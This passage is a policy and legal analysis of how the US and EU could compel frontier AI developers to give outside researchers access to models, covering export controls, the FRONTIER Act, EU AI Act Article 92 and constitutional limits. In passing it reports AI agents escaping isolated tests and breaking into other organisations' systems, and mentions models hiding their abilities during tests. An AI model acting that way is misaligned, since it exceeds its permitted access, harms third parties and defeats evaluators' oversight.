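Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that these letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

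The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate rule lets Commerce require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Probably neither power covers ordinary use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the export rules let companies give finished software to foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model shouldn't make every answer an export.

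Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had said in three published opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department doesn't already have it. The military intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country.

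Commerce would have a better case against a researcher who worked directly on the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. If so, letting a foreign member of a university team read them could be an export to that person's home country, even if it happened in California. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule on exporting weights, but another letter could impose a licence requirement overnight. A broker would therefore need to know each researcher's nationality and plan for losing part of a team mid-project.

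### What Anthropic promised

Commerce Secretary Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic in the letter that ended the controls. The company would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these mentions access for outside researchers.

In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the government's testers and a significant amount of computing power. Outside researchers got a programme for reporting ways around Fable's safeguards, which requires only ordinary access to a released model.

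It is hard to say how much of this the government demanded, because the specific terms are undisclosed, as Spencer Fane notes, and Anthropic had already been giving the government early access for nearly two years. But Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, without specifying any criteria, hearing or appeal. Breaking those commitments would therefore be far riskier for Anthropic than ignoring an MOU.

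### Licensing without a statute

Critics argue that the government now has a licensing system that Congress never passed. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created one, but argues that together the steps amount to one. In its account, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, a step Sam Altman publicly called "bad news", because it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without any agreed threshold for what is too dangerous.

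The government's position has some support. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least "facially plausible", and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The June order's no-licensing clause was no obstacle, since Commerce relied on other laws.

Just Security predicted that the courts would immediately stop a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which left the courts little time to act. Even with a weak legal theory, the government can keep a model off the market for 18 days if defying the controls risks criminal penalties.

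"De facto licensing" fairly describes the effect on developers, but the arrangement would be of little use to a broker. Congress could make research access one of the published conditions in an ordinary licensing law, but the government's framework has no published conditions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders can't even tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Export controls also exist to keep technology away from people, so Commerce would struggle to explain why an export licence should require a developer to give more people access.

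NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order is a more useful foundation, because the government's benchmark for dangerous capabilities could later support a mandatory system. The benchmark would help Congress decide which models need a licence, but it measures only hacking ability.

### Which other existing powers might work?

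LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memo written while Biden's AI order was in force, surveyed the government's existing powers. It concluded that they couldn't support a full licensing system, but that several could support parts of one.

| Existing power | What it could do for access | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: gathering information | Make developers report on their models and tests | Officials have mostly used it for surveys of an industry; a report is not access to a model |
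| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Protect developers from antitrust suits if they agree on common access rules | A developer can decline to join |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a model | They don't cover Americans' access, and generally exempt published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings that involve foreigners | It needs a declared emergency that originates largely abroad, and exempts "informational materials" |
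| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers | Require outside audits in settlements; demand information for industry studies | Settlements need a suspected offence, and studies collect information only |
| Procurement terms | Make access a condition of government contracts | A developer can give up the contracts |

The Defense Production Act also needs regular renewal. Congress's 2019 extension ran only until September 2025, so a broker that relied on the act would depend on further extensions.

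The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in data security cases it has obtained settlements that require third-party audits. If a developer advertised that independent researchers could examine its models and then turned them all away, the FTC might treat the advertisement as deceptive. It would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, and a developer could avoid the problem by not promising access.

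Procurement is the most promising of these powers. A president can set purchasing conditions by executive order, without waiting for Congress to pass a rider. Courts require such conditions to have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI expected AI safety conditions to meet that test. There is a decent argument that an access clause would too, because outside research can reveal defects before the government buys a model.

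LawAI may have been too optimistic, because several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's attempt to use the same purchasing law to require vaccinations for contractors' staff. Those rulings also cast doubt on the memo's bolder idea of forbidding government contractors from doing business with developers that refuse the conditions. Such a ban could pressure a developer that sells nothing to the government, but it would stretch a law about efficient purchasing a long way.

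### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether the developer is still training it, using it internally or selling it. The bill would not require developers to get permission before release.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million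 a day, and deliberate violations could carry up to 10 years in prison.

This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic got in June, but it wouldn't necessarily be quicker. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the Secretary could impose similar controls under the bill and end them before any non-constitutional challenge could begin.

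An emergency order could create a temporary access condition. The Secretary must state the criteria for lifting the order, and may define a restriction by the absence of particular safeguards. An order could therefore suspend a model until independent experts had confirmed that a fix worked. But the Secretary must lift the order once the imminent risk is gone, even if the experts never had access, so the order wouldn't support research into anything other than that risk.

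Orders could also hinder researchers. The bill doesn't exempt safety research, and an order binds anyone who knows about it and takes part in the suspended activity. If the Secretary suspended all internal use of a model, a visiting team might have to stop the experiments that could explain the danger. The bill should let such work continue under supervision.

Another clause makes this procedure the only way to restrict models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action by an agency or the president that limits or puts conditions on a developer's work with a model, if that risk is a substantial part of the reason. An action outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

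The clause is aimed at episodes like June's, but it might not have prevented that one. Commerce based its letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, which isn't obviously a claim of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic would have had to persuade a court that the stated reason wasn't the real one. The clause also wouldn't affect most access conditions, such as a purchasing rule that favoured developers open to researchers, because they wouldn't depend on any imminent danger.

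### A reward for opting in

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, a co-author of *Kicking the Tires*, proposes a voluntary alternative. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that choose to apply. Certification would protect developers from some lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Developers could still release models without certification.

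Congress made a similar bargain in 2002, when it limited liability after an attack for companies whose anti-terrorism products win government approval. In 2025, California legislators proposed a version for AI, SB 813, but it didn't become law.

A broker could use this scheme if certification required developers to admit approved researchers. Developers would have less reason to oppose this than a ban on release, and the government wouldn't have to decide which models may be sold. Protection from lawsuits might also make companies worry less about what researchers find.

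However, the less a developer feared lawsuits, the less it would value protection from them. A developer that expected to win in court, or had a particularly embarrassing model, could decide to forgo the protection and keep its privacy. Like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, the certifying bodies would compete for developers' business, so the government would have to set a minimum level of access. People harmed by misuse would also be worse off, because they would lose the chance to sue the developer. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act gives private assessors, but not developers, broad immunity from lawsuits.

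I would expect a licence condition to get researchers into more companies, and certification to be easier to pass.

### The university team's request

As they stand, none of these instruments would give the university team access to the unreleased model's weights. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the developer would have to give the weights to the Energy Department if the department asked for them. The team would see them only if the department recruited it for a classified assessment, and the team then couldn't publish freely.

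If that act were amended to add a duty to admit approved researchers, the team could gain access. The threat of a blocked launch would matter if the developer planned to release the model, and the daily fine would apply even if it didn't. The amendment would also have to give the team a right to publish, which the current text lacks.

Export controls give the team no access and could exclude its foreign members. A purchasing condition or a certification scheme might change the developer's mind, but the developer could still refuse and accept the consequences.

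## What does the EU AI Act already allow, and could it support a broker?

The EU already has a power that the American bills only propose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to give it access to a model, including its weights, and to fine the developer for refusing. It can appoint outside experts to examine the model. But those experts work on the Commission's questions, and researchers with other questions have no right to apply for access.

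The AI Act became law in 2024 and covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Its term for a developer is "provider". The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### Article 92, step by step

The European Commission's text of *Article 92*, as amended in July 2026, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model for two purposes, after consulting a board of member states' representatives.

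One reason the AI Office can evaluate a model is to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under its separate power to request documents was insufficient. A provider that answers those requests fully may therefore never have to give the Office access to its model for a compliance check.

The other purpose is to investigate systemic risks in the most capable models, which by default means those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that comes from such a model's advanced capabilities. For this purpose, the text doesn't require a request for documents first.

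That covers more than the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risks. A study of whether a model gives poorer patients worse medical advice might qualify, because it concerns both health and discrimination. But the risk must be specific to highly capable models, and much weaker models can also give biased advice.

The Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. If it then requests access, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

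Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million, well above the $365 million that a year of refusal could cost under the FRONTIER Act. But the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a laboratory that has raised billions and has almost no revenue could easily afford to refuse.

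It isn't clear whether the Commission can also charge for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but the power it grants is to impose fines.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 92 gives officials no power to enter a company's offices and take what they need, so a determined developer could resist for a long time.

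It would risk more than a fine, though. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For most developers, losing the European market would be worse than a fine of 3 percent of turnover.

### How deep the access goes

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20 and in force since August 10.

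Access may include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access the provider's employees have, which is more than Transluce's contract with OpenAI provides.

The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand weights when queries would be enough. Its decision must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, and may also set minimum speeds. Without a minimum speed, a provider could technically comply by offering an interface too slow for thousands of tests. The provider also must not impose other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

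The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could see the tests might work out what the Commission suspected, or train the model to pass them.

The draft was slightly tougher on providers than the final text. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, it would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" their logging measures, whereas the final text covers only "disable". The final text also gives providers at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft.

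A research broker would have trouble getting the same rule on logging. Companies use logs to find out who copied something, and developers would be much more worried about dozens of visiting academics than about a few people working for the Commission. A reasonable compromise would be for the broker to keep the logs and show them to the developer only if it suspected a leak.

### Who the experts are

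The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and has three ways to find them. It can publish an open call, and may keep the successful applicants on a standing list from which it can appoint people without another selection procedure. It can directly appoint members of the Act's scientific panel. Or it can buy the work under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

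All these experts must meet the criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*: expertise in AI, independence from any provider, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. To judge independence, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before, and the expert's contracts with any provider, including those not under evaluation, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

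This could exclude some of the most knowledgeable experts. Apollo Research and Transluce both signed contracts with OpenAI in autumn 2026. If the Commission wanted either of them to evaluate any company's model before late 2027, it would have to consider those contracts, though the regulation doesn't make such contracts disqualifying. The same would apply to a university laboratory that has accepted free credits from a developer, and perhaps even to one that pays for an ordinary API account.

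A provider can object that an expert isn't independent or competent, but it has no veto. The Commission can dismiss the expert on the basis of such an objection only if the provider proves it "manifestly and unequivocally". Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, by contrast, the developer would choose its own assessor.

The regulation refers to experts' owners, managers and staff, which suggests that organisations can apply as well as individuals. A university laboratory could therefore join the standing list, if the Commission sets one up.

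On June 1, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 members of the scientific panel, who have two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they serve personally and can't delegate their work, so a professor on the panel couldn't hand an evaluation to doctoral students. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else. Applicants also needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's 2025 call. Suitable candidates who weren't appointed go on a reserve list to fill vacancies.

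### What the Commission has done since August

On August 24 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of these providers. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

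*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes the questions as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. A spokesman said most of them concerned safety and copyright.

During tests in the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and attention turned to these incidents in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

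None of these accounts mentions an order for access to a model or the appointment of an expert under Article 92. That is unsurprising after four months, since the Office must find a company's answers insufficient before it can run a compliance check. If the Office is again dissatisfied with the answers about the break-ins, the break-ins would be obvious cases for the first evaluation.

Limited staffing may slow the AI Office down. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A unit this small can't examine many models in depth alone, so it has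 a practical reason to use outside experts.

### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that happen before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, according to the text on AGORA, a database of AI laws. This exclusion is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study an unreleased model.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial to gather data outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into another company's systems doesn't clearly meet that definition if, like OpenAI's agents, it escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore reported doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape.

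*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company uses but never releases publicly. The Act's preamble partly supports this, since it exempts a provider's own model only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It would be hard to argue that a model that writes much of the code for a company's products meets those conditions.

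The Commission has a better chance of obtaining early versions of a released model. In guidelines from July 2025, it said that a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and that the provider's later work on it counts as part of the same model. Once the finished model is on the market, the Commission could plausibly ask for an intermediate version to find out when a behaviour first appeared. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the developer may already have deleted that version.

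So the Commission has a good claim to earlier versions of a released model, an arguable claim to a model in heavy internal use, and a weak claim to one still in training that nobody uses yet.

### Is the standing list a broker in embryo?

The EU AI Act could support a broker in some respects. To keep a standing list, the Commission would have to judge which applicants are competent and independent, and check how they protect secrets. It could then place people from the list inside an unwilling company, with access to the weights, which no American body can do. Vetting people and compelling access are the hardest parts of a broker to create.

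But the list would not serve researchers as a broker would. A broker starts with a researcher's question and looks for a model, whereas the Commission decides which model to examine and why, and then looks for someone to do the work. A university team on the list would have no right to propose a study, and no right to an answer or an appeal if it proposed one anyway.

The results would also belong to the Commission. Article 78 requires its experts to keep what they learn confidential, and neither Article 92 nor the July regulation gives them a right to publish.

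A researcher could try to use the scientific panel to influence what the Commission investigates. The panel can hold a public hearing to collect outside evidence if three members ask for one. A majority of the members, 31 of the current 60, can then send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to describe the facts and the reasons for concern. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it, and its options include evaluating the model.

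A team with worrying results from a public version of a model could therefore trigger a deeper examination. That would be valuable for safety, but the team would take part only if the Commission appointed it.

*Article 91* also lets the European Commission request documents and other information from a provider on the panel's behalf when the panel needs them for its tasks. A third of the panel's members must support the request, and only the two or three members working on the task may see the reply. Outside researchers can't see it, and the request doesn't give anyone access to the model.

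The Commission could make the list more useful to academics without changing the Act. It could invite listed teams to suggest evaluations and choose those that fit one of the two permitted purposes. Each contract could also allow the team to publish its methods and any results that reveal no secrets. This arrangement would suit work on deception or loss of control, but the Commission would have to refuse a study that served only scientific curiosity.

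### What the Commission can change by itself

If a delegated or implementing act could create access for researchers, nobody would have to reopen the AI Act.

A delegated act supplements a law or amends its less important parts, such as a technical annex. The EU treaties reserve a law's "essential elements" for the legislature, which consists of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. *Article 97* of the AI Act lists the parts of the Act that the European Commission may change this way. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, extend that period by another three, or revoke the Commission's power altogether.

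The July regulation on evaluations is an implementing act, which sets uniform conditions for applying existing rules. Under the procedure the AI Act uses for evaluations, a committee of member states' representatives votes on the draft, and the Parliament has no veto.

The table lists all the delegated powers and the implementing powers most relevant to access.

| Article | Type of act | What the Commission can set or change | Could it create researcher access? |
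|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delegated | Where product safety laws can replace some of the Act's rules | No |
| 6, 7 | Delegated | Which AI systems count as high-risk | No |
| 11, 43, 47 | Delegated | Paperwork and checks for high-risk systems | No |
| 30 | Delegated | Details of notifying the bodies that certify high-risk systems | No |
| 51, 52 | Delegated | The compute threshold and other criteria for systemic risk | No, but it could open more models to the Commission |
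| 53 | Delegated | What providers must document about general-purpose models | No; it could add information, but the Act fixes who receives it |
| 68 | Implementing | How the scientific panel works | No; the Act fixes the panel's tasks |
| 92 | Implementing | How evaluations work and how the Commission selects experts | Only for work that serves the Commission's two purposes |
| 101 | Implementing | The procedure for fines | No |

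Article 92 comes closest, since it lets the Commission decide how to involve independent experts. But those experts evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, for two reasons set out in the article. Adding "vetted researchers" with their own questions to the July regulation would give academics a new right to enter a company, and an implementing act can't create one.

The courts enforce this limit. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled an implementing measure on patrols at the EU's sea borders because it gave border guards powers that required political choices by the legislature. Forcing a company to show its most valuable property to outsiders would surely require such a choice too.

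Another possible route is Article 56, which as originally adopted let the Commission write common rules for providers of general-purpose models if the industry's code of practice proved inadequate. Those rules could perhaps give more detail on how providers use external evaluators. But the Commission judged the code adequate in 2025, and common rules could only spell out duties that the Act already puts on providers. Those duties include evaluating their models, which is different from giving access to outsiders who want to evaluate them.

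### How Europe gave researchers access to platforms

The EU has created this kind of right before, in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to data held by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, did not pass.

A researcher applies to a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be safe. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, or judge how well a platform's measures against them work. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

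The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

Researchers must commit to making their results public, free of charge, within a reasonable time after finishing the research. A platform therefore can't offer access on condition that the findings stay private.

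Article 40 also requires the Commission to set the technical conditions by delegated act. The Commission adopted that act in July 2025 and it took effect in October, three years after the law was passed. The legislature had made the political decision to give researchers access and left the procedure to the Commission. The AI Act also leaves much procedure to the Commission, but it contains no decision to give researchers access.

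A three-year wait for the delegated act could also be too long for AI, because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. An AI version should set a deadline for the act and let researchers apply under basic rules until it is in place.

Some evidence suggests that the EU will enforce access for researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because it had obstructed researchers who wanted data that was already public. Access to public data is an easier case than vetted access to private data, and much easier than access to model weights.

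Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could help a few AI researchers directly. If a chatbot's search function counts as a very large search engine, researchers can request data about the risks it poses in the EU, perhaps including how it answers questions about elections. But the article covers access to data, and a court would be unlikely to read it as a right to experiment on the model's weights.

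### What an amendment would have to say

Adding research to the purposes in Article 92 would be the smallest change and quick to draft. But the AI Office uses Article 92 to enforce the law, so developers would treat every visiting academic as an investigator. A separate article modelled on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act would be better.

The new article would have to specify who qualifies as a vetted researcher and which subjects they may study. It should list access to the weights, along with the other kinds of access in the July regulation, instead of leaving the depth of access to later negotiation. It should also give researchers the right to publish and to challenge a refusal.

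The legislature would need to add an exception to the exclusion in Article 2(8) to cover unreleased models. Developers would fight this harder than anything else in the amendment. A compromise might cover models that a company already uses internally on a large scale, but not those still in training.

The Commission would need a delegated power to set the technical details, which means adding the new article to the list in Article 97. The rules on fines would need less change, because Article 101 already covers violations of the Act's relevant provisions.

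Vetting should be separate from enforcement, as in the American platform bill. The AI Office handles enforcement, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, is one candidate for vetting. The Centre already helps run the scientific panel's secretariat. But like the AI Office, it is part of the Commission, so the law would also need limits on passing researchers' findings to the enforcers.

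Only the Commission can formally propose such an amendment, though the Parliament can ask it to. Amending the Act needn't take long. The Commission proposed the latest changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council adopted them the following July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That law also created a new delegated power.

But its purpose was to make the Act easier to comply with. The new power lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where other product laws already give equal protection. A duty to admit academics would add to companies' burdens just after the EU had acted to reduce them. The summer's break-ins may have made the EU more open to such a duty, since they happened in the same month as the vote and the Commission asked about external evaluation in its first questions afterwards.

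### What the code of practice promises meanwhile

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way.

The code's safety chapter says that signatories will have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release. The company chooses the evaluators, and it can skip external testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

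It must give them "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code doesn't define what these mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest they correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They think black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a sudden jump in abilities might justify white-box access. This is a sensible reading, but a developer that offered only queries could still argue that it had followed the code.

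The more useful promise for academics is that, after release, signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They are supposed to publish their criteria for judging applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow some basic rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

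This is the closest Europe comes to giving researchers a right to apply for access. But the companies write the criteria and judge the applications, and the code gives rejected teams no appeal. The access must also serve the monitoring of systemic risk, and the code doesn't promise access to model weights. A broker could help by publishing each company's criteria side by side. It could also keep a record of the companies' refusals, which would be useful to the AI Office when it has to decide whether a signatory is keeping its commitments.

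The Office is still working out who should count as a qualified evaluator. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to an online workshop on the question, planned for July. It said the workshop would not cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission appoints itself. A laboratory could therefore have to prove its independence twice, under different rules. A single vetting process for both would save everyone work and be a natural first job for a European broker.

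The same notice mentions a Network of Evaluators, which people joined by giving their consent at workshops in December 2024 or April 2025. The network is therefore closer to a contact list than to an accreditation scheme, but the Office can use it to find evaluators to ask.

### The university team's request

The AI Act would not let a broker get the university team access to the weights. The Commission could order the developer to provide access, but only if the Act covers the unreleased model, and only to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The team would get access only if the Commission appointed it, and it would then be working on the Commission's question.

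As an appointed expert, the team would have no right to publish its findings. Under the code of practice, it would have a promise that it could publish, but only for models already on the market and without access to their weights. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also guarantees publication, but it doesn't cover the companies or the kind of access the team would need.

The amendment described above could make the answer to both questions yes. The EU already has the powers and would need to add a right to apply and a right to publish, while Congress would have to create both the powers and the rights.

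## How far can a state compel access without breaching constitutional and property rights?

A carefully drafted law could probably require developers in the United States and the EU to give access to outside researchers as well as government testers. A developer would almost certainly challenge it, and in the US could argue that an access order is an unreasonable search, takes property without payment, interferes with free speech, or comes from someone without the power to issue it. No American court is known to have ruled on an order to open a model's weights, so the best guides are cases about junkyards, hotels, pesticides and drug prices.

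### When may officials inspect a business?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Officials normally need a warrant or the owner's consent to enter the private parts of a business.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court held that the government may inspect "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant if it has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, needs warrantless inspections for the rules to work, and has a statute that limits inspectors' discretion much as a warrant would.

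The Court kept this exception narrow in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers. The Court struck it down 5–4 because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards.

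It is doubtful that frontier AI would count as a fifth closely regulated industry, since the first state laws on it took effect only in 2026. The government could reply that hotels pose no special danger to the public, whereas AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July. But a legislature could avoid this argument by giving the developer ten days to object to a judge. Surprise matters much less when a team plans to spend weeks studying a model than when police are looking for stolen cars.

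The developer would also have to preserve the model while the judge decided. In *Patel* the Court suggested that police could guard a register until the hearing if they suspected the hotel might tamper with it.

The judge would then ask whether the demand was relevant to a lawful purpose, limited in scope and specific enough not to be unreasonably burdensome. An order for eight weeks' access to one model's weights, to find out whether the model hides its abilities during tests, should pass, but an order for "all models and systems" might not.

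A developer could object under the Fourth Amendment to academics who accompany government inspectors to pursue their own questions. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), officers with an arrest warrant took a newspaper reporter and a photographer into a family's home. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the journalists weren't helping to carry out the warrant. Businesses get less protection than homes, but the same reasoning could apply to them. The best answer is to make independent research a stated purpose of the statute, so that the researchers are there to do what the order authorises.

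### When does access take a trade secret?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides registered, and the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government had taken them depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

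From October 1972 to September 1978, the pesticide law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no good claim for data it submitted before or after that period. The earlier law had made no such promise, and the later law openly allowed the disclosure, yet Monsanto kept submitting data in return for permission to sell its products.

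A broker would need to give developers advance notice and promise them confidentiality. Notice weakens a later claim that the access came as a surprise. The promise makes developers more willing to cooperate, but gives them a strong claim for compensation if the broker breaks it.

A model's weights clearly look like a trade secret, because they are valuable, rivals don't have them and developers guard them. The law safest against a takings claim would cover only models whose training began after it passed. California took a greater risk with AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, including for models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that this retroactive reach could strengthen a takings claim.

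xAI made that claim in a lawsuit in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had argued in general terms and hadn't alleged that its datasets or its methods of cleaning them were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. A developer defending its weights could be much more specific, so xAI's failure doesn't help a broker much.

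A more useful precedent is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, including California. The case concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their costs, profits and reasons for large price increases to a state agency, which may publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023, the companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the agency had published none.

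The court rejected the claim that publishing information under this public-interest exception would automatically be a taking. It weighed the economic harm, the company's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that all three favoured Oregon. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed with the majority on property, because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a similar exception.

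The Supreme Court may yet decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack reasonable expectations about their trade secrets, as the drug companies' association, PhRMA (2026), has asked it to. xAI filed a supporting brief, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case.

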